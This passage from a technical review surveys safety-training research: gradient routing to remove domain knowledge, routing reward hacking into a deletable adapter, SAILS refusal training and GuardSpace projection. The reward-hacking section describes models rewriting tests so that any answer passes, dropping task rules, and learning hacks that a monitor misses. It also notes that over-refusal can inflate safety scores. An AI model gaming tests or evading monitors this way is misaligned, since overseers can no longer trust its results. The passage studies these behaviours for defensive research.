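To catch up, the masked model had to be trained on the equivalent of two-thirds of the roughly 137 million biology tokens in the original training data, which is closer to learning the subject from scratch than to recovering it.

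The table's comparison is imperfect because the filtered models still learn some biology from articles on other subjects, and because a model that is worse in general may learn any subject more slowly. To check for the second problem, Shilov and colleagues stopped training the filtered models early, when their general loss matched the masked model's. In the later stages of relearning, the masked model then did about the same as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's general weakness therefore probably explains its small lead over the weakly filtered model, but it doesn't explain its large lead over RMU.

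An earlier test was less favourable to routing. Cloud and colleagues trained a 28-million-parameter model on stories, routed those that mention forests or trees to extra neurons, and deleted the neurons. They then fine-tuned the model on 64 such stories. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to this fine-tuning, and routing did no better than RMU after the researchers corrected for the general damage it caused. Routing beat filtering only when some labels were missing.

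### From millions to billions of parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to several domains at once and to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small feed-forward module for each domain to every block, alongside a large core that is always on. When the text is about virology, for example, the core and the virology module run together. The module always learns from this text, but the core does so only some of the time. On general text the core learns, occasionally with a random module switched on so that it learns to work with one present. A developer can later switch modules on or off for different users.

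The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each domain had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion for general text. The core learned from half of the domain batches, so the separation was deliberately incomplete.

Roland and colleagues convert each loss into a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means that the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. A model that never trained on a subject still scores above zero, because general text contains a good deal of information about any subject. In a small experiment with children's stories, a filtered model reached 0.65 on one category it had never trained on, and GRAM reached 0.61 on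 the same category with its module off. On the core stories, the filtered model averaged 0.96 and GRAM averaged 0.94.

With real domains, GRAM performed close to the separately filtered models on general text, on the domain switched on and on the domains switched off. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain. GRAM and the filtered models still performed similarly, but MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible, lost most of its effect.

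This is a weaker attack than the one on the Wikipedia models. It uses half a million tokens, little more than 1% of what each domain contributed to training, and measures how far a model recovers with that much data rather than how much data it needs to recover fully. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to partly recover with more data.

As models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtered models and GRAM both fell further behind an ordinary model of the same size on the removed domains. They also became harder to retrain, but the test design partly explains this, because the fine-tuning budget stayed the same while the training data grew. The two largest sizes had only one run each. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM scored suspiciously well on virology with the module on, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their choice of settings. They haven't tested whether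 the separation survives instruction tuning.

Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate LoRA adapter for each domain. This simpler method did about as well as gradient routing when every text had a label. Gradient routing did better in two other situations. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored lower on the removed domains (0.60) than filtering or LoRA (0.85 each). With all four domains switched on, GRAM's virology score stayed the same, whereas adding several LoRA adapters together made the model worse at virology and the other subjects, evidently because separately trained adapters can interfere with one another.

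Training a module to be removable also doesn't guarantee that it uses a separate subspace of the residual stream. A module with 640 neurons can write to up to 640 directions in each block, and GRAM's training doesn't require these to be perpendicular to the directions that the core or other modules use. A model could pass every removal test even if its virology and cybersecurity activations overlapped heavily. Of these experiments, only the one with "California" assigned a direction in the stream.

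### Routing a behaviour

Reward hacking is a behaviour in which a model earns a high score in training by means that its developers didn't intend, such as rewriting a test so that any answer passes. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to train this behaviour into a removable part. They added two adapters to every block of a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete, and trained them by reinforcement learning with a monitor that recognises some hacks but not others:

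- If the monitor flags an answer, only the adapter for deletion learns from it, at double strength.
- If the monitor doesn't flag it, both adapters learn from it.
- In between, the adapter to be kept practises alone on programming problems that can't be hacked.

The monitor doesn't affect the reward, so evading it doesn't increase the reward. In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to write an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number and return it with a test function. The reward depended only on whether the expression passed the returned test. The monitor detected when the model replaced the test with a trivial one, but missed other hacks, such as removing the rule that each number may appear only once.

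| Training | Answers with hacks |
|---|---|
| Penalty for flagged answers | About 26%, by removing the rule |
| Routing, both adapters on | Up to 38%, by trivial tests |
| Routing, one adapter deleted | Close to 0% |
| No routing, one adapter deleted | About 22% |

With routing and deletion, the model also solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before on a version of the task that can't be hacked. The last row shows the result of ordinary training, which used the same adapters without routing. Deleting one of those adapters left much of the hacking in place, so the separation came from the routing and not from the architecture.

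This experiment provides little evidence about hacks that the monitor misses, because the model never learned any. Trivial tests already earned the full reward, so no other method could earn more. Ward and colleagues therefore trained a 135-million-parameter model on six toy tasks, some of which produced undetected hacks during training. In one task, the model earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed" to answers about colour, and the monitor missed only "indeed". Penalising flagged answers taught the model to use "indeed" every time. Routing led to less hacking than the other methods across the six tasks, but often lowered scores on the task itself.

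A third experiment used supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on coding tasks, with only a fifth of the hacks labelled. When a prompt told the models to cheat, the routed model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while the untrained model and one trained only on honest solutions each cheated on about 30%. Deletion therefore did more than return the routed model to its earlier state. The model may have become less willing to follow the instruction to cheat, which Ward and colleagues note could be undesirable in practice. The result comes from one training run per method.

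The reason for these results is unclear. In exploratory runs on the toy tasks, the two adapters' gradient sizes differed less clearly than Shilov and colleagues had found for Spanish, so Ward and colleagues consider their own evidence for absorption weak.

### Starting refusal training from chosen directions

Mou and colleagues let LoRA find its own subspace when they trained models to refuse. SAILS, the method of *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, chooses a subspace first and starts training there. It works as follows:

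1. Run safe and unsafe answers through a base model, and record how strongly each direction of a published sparse autoencoder responds at a few layers.
2. Select the 30% of the autoencoder's directions whose average strength differs most between the two sets.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the selected directions, and keep the leading 16 components as the safety subspace.
4. Start LoRA's output matrix B from these 16 directions, multiplied by 0.1, instead of from zeros.
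5. Fine-tune on about 11,500 conversations in which an assistant resisted attempts to provoke it, plus some general instructions.

The table gives the percentage of safe answers on held-out prompts of the same kind and the average score on five general-capability benchmarks. The official models are the developers' instruction-tuned versions.

| Model | Safe: LoRA | Safe: SAILS | Safe: official model | General: before | General: LoRA | General: SAILS |
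|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.6% | 96.8% | 94.6% | 0.431 | 0.362 | 0.366 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 0.411 | 0.350 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.8% | 0.674 | 0.652 | 0.670 |

SAILS trained about 0.2% of the parameters and did better than full fine-tuning, which reached 92.2% on Gemma 2 9B. The general score for Gemma 2 2B is uncertain because the paper gives 0.366 in one table and 0.400 in another. None of the five general benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmless requests. The comparison needs such a test because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

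The paper's theorem in favour of autoencoders mainly assumes that the autoencoder is monosemantic, meaning that each concept has its own autoencoder direction, which responds very little to other concepts and closely matches the direction the model uses. It also assumes that safety-relevant concepts differ in average strength between safe and unsafe answers, and that no other concepts do. Under these assumptions, the standard method's irreducible error is √(r − 1) for a safety subspace of rank r.

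That error arises only because *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* defines the standard method as returning a single vector, the difference between the two averages. Suppose two concepts matter for safety, with directions (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and each is stronger by 1 in safe answers. The average difference is (1, 1, 0), which lies in the plane of the two concepts but cannot span it alone, so the error is √(2 − 1) = 1. If the two concepts vary independently from prompt to prompt, applying SVD to the individual differences, as Sharma and colleagues do, could recover the whole plane without an autoencoder. The theorem therefore supports using more than one direction, but it gives much less reason to use an autoencoder.

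The real autoencoders also fall well short of the assumptions. According to automated descriptions, only about 35% of the selected directions concern safety, compared with fewer than 5% of randomly chosen ones. If step 2 applies to the whole autoencoder, it selects about 4,900 directions in Gemma 2 2B, more than twice the 2,304 dimensions of the stream. The 16 leading components of such a large set may reflect what decoder directions in general have in common more than they reflect safety.

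Training then moves the adapter's subspace far from where it started, by an average angle of 41 to 54 degrees. If all the angles were equal, this would correspond to an overlap of 0.35 to 0.57, which is far above chance but well short of a full match. A penalty for leaving the initial subspace reduced the angle to between 10 and 13 degrees, but in Gemma 2 2B it also lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8% to 95.2%. The chosen directions therefore appear to work slightly better as a starting point than as a constraint. Starting B from 16 random perpendicular directions of the same length would show how much of the benefit depends on the autoencoder.

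### Keeping later training away from harmful inputs

GuardSpace, the method of *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, protects refusals that a model has already learned. Instead of looking for directions that produce refusal, it stops later training from changing how each layer responds to harmful prompts:

1. Run 520 harmful prompts through the model, record the inputs X to each weight matrix W, and calculate C = XXᵀ.
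2. Apply SVD to WC. The components with large singular values matter most for harmful prompts, and the method freezes them.
3. Start the trainable LoRA matrices A and B from the 128 components with the smallest singular values, which matter least for those prompts.
4. From a second set of 520 harmful prompts, find the directions that the inputs never use. These directions form the null space, and a matrix P projects onto it.
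5. Fine-tune A and B, but apply P to the input before it reaches them.

With W′ for the frozen part of the weights, the layer's output for an input x is

W′x + BAPx

For a harmful input x, Px is zero, so changing A and B doesn't affect the output. Suppose each input has three numbers, and the third is always zero for harmful prompts. P then keeps only the third number. Training can't change the output for a harmful prompt with the input (2, 3, 0), but it can change the output for a mathematics problem with the input (1, 0, 4), because the third number isn't zero.

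If this holds exactly in every layer, the model's response to those prompts can't change. In practice it can hold only approximately, because 520 prompts of 20 tokens each would give 10,400 input vectors, enough to use all of a layer's 4,096 dimensions to some extent. The method presumably treats barely used directions as unused. New harmful prompts may also use directions that the sample did not.

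The approximation works well in the published tests. The table shows results after training on mathematical word problems. The harmful score is the percentage of answers a classifier flags as unsafe when the model responds to new malicious prompts.

| Model | Harmful: before | Harmful: LoRA | Harmful: GuardSpace | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: LoRA | Accuracy: GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
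| Llama 2 7B | 2.4 | 56.0 | 3.6 | 13.8% | 23.8% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 4.8 | 30.0 | 3.2 | 49.0% | 66.4% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.0 | 50.0 | 2.8 | 77.2% | 69.8% | 70.2% |

The training data for Llama included 10% unsafe examples. When that share was 20%, the harmful score was 60.0 with LoRA and 2.4 with GuardSpace. Across mathematics, sentiment and news classification, GuardSpace kept Llama's average harmful score at its original 2.4 and raised average accuracy to 69.8%, compared with 67.5% for LoRA.

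The split in step 2 adds little to the projection's protection, since initializing A and B in the ordinary way raised Llama's harmful score only from 3.6 to 5.2. The number of prompts used for the projection matters more. The harmful score was 24.8 with 120 prompts and settled at 4 to 6 with more than 220.

These results could occur without a subspace specific to safety. The projection protects everything the model does with the directions that harmful prompts activate, including processing ordinary grammar. A useful control would be a projection built from 520 harmless requests, which might protect refusal nearly as well.

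Word problems and malicious requests are also very different kinds of text, which makes it easier to change the model's response to one and not the other. A rule against recommending doses would be harder to preserve. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on clinical notes, the model would have to learn from text about drugs and quantities while the projection blocked changes along the directions used for questions about doses. If the notes and the questions used mostly the same directions, the model could keep the rule only by learning less from the notes.
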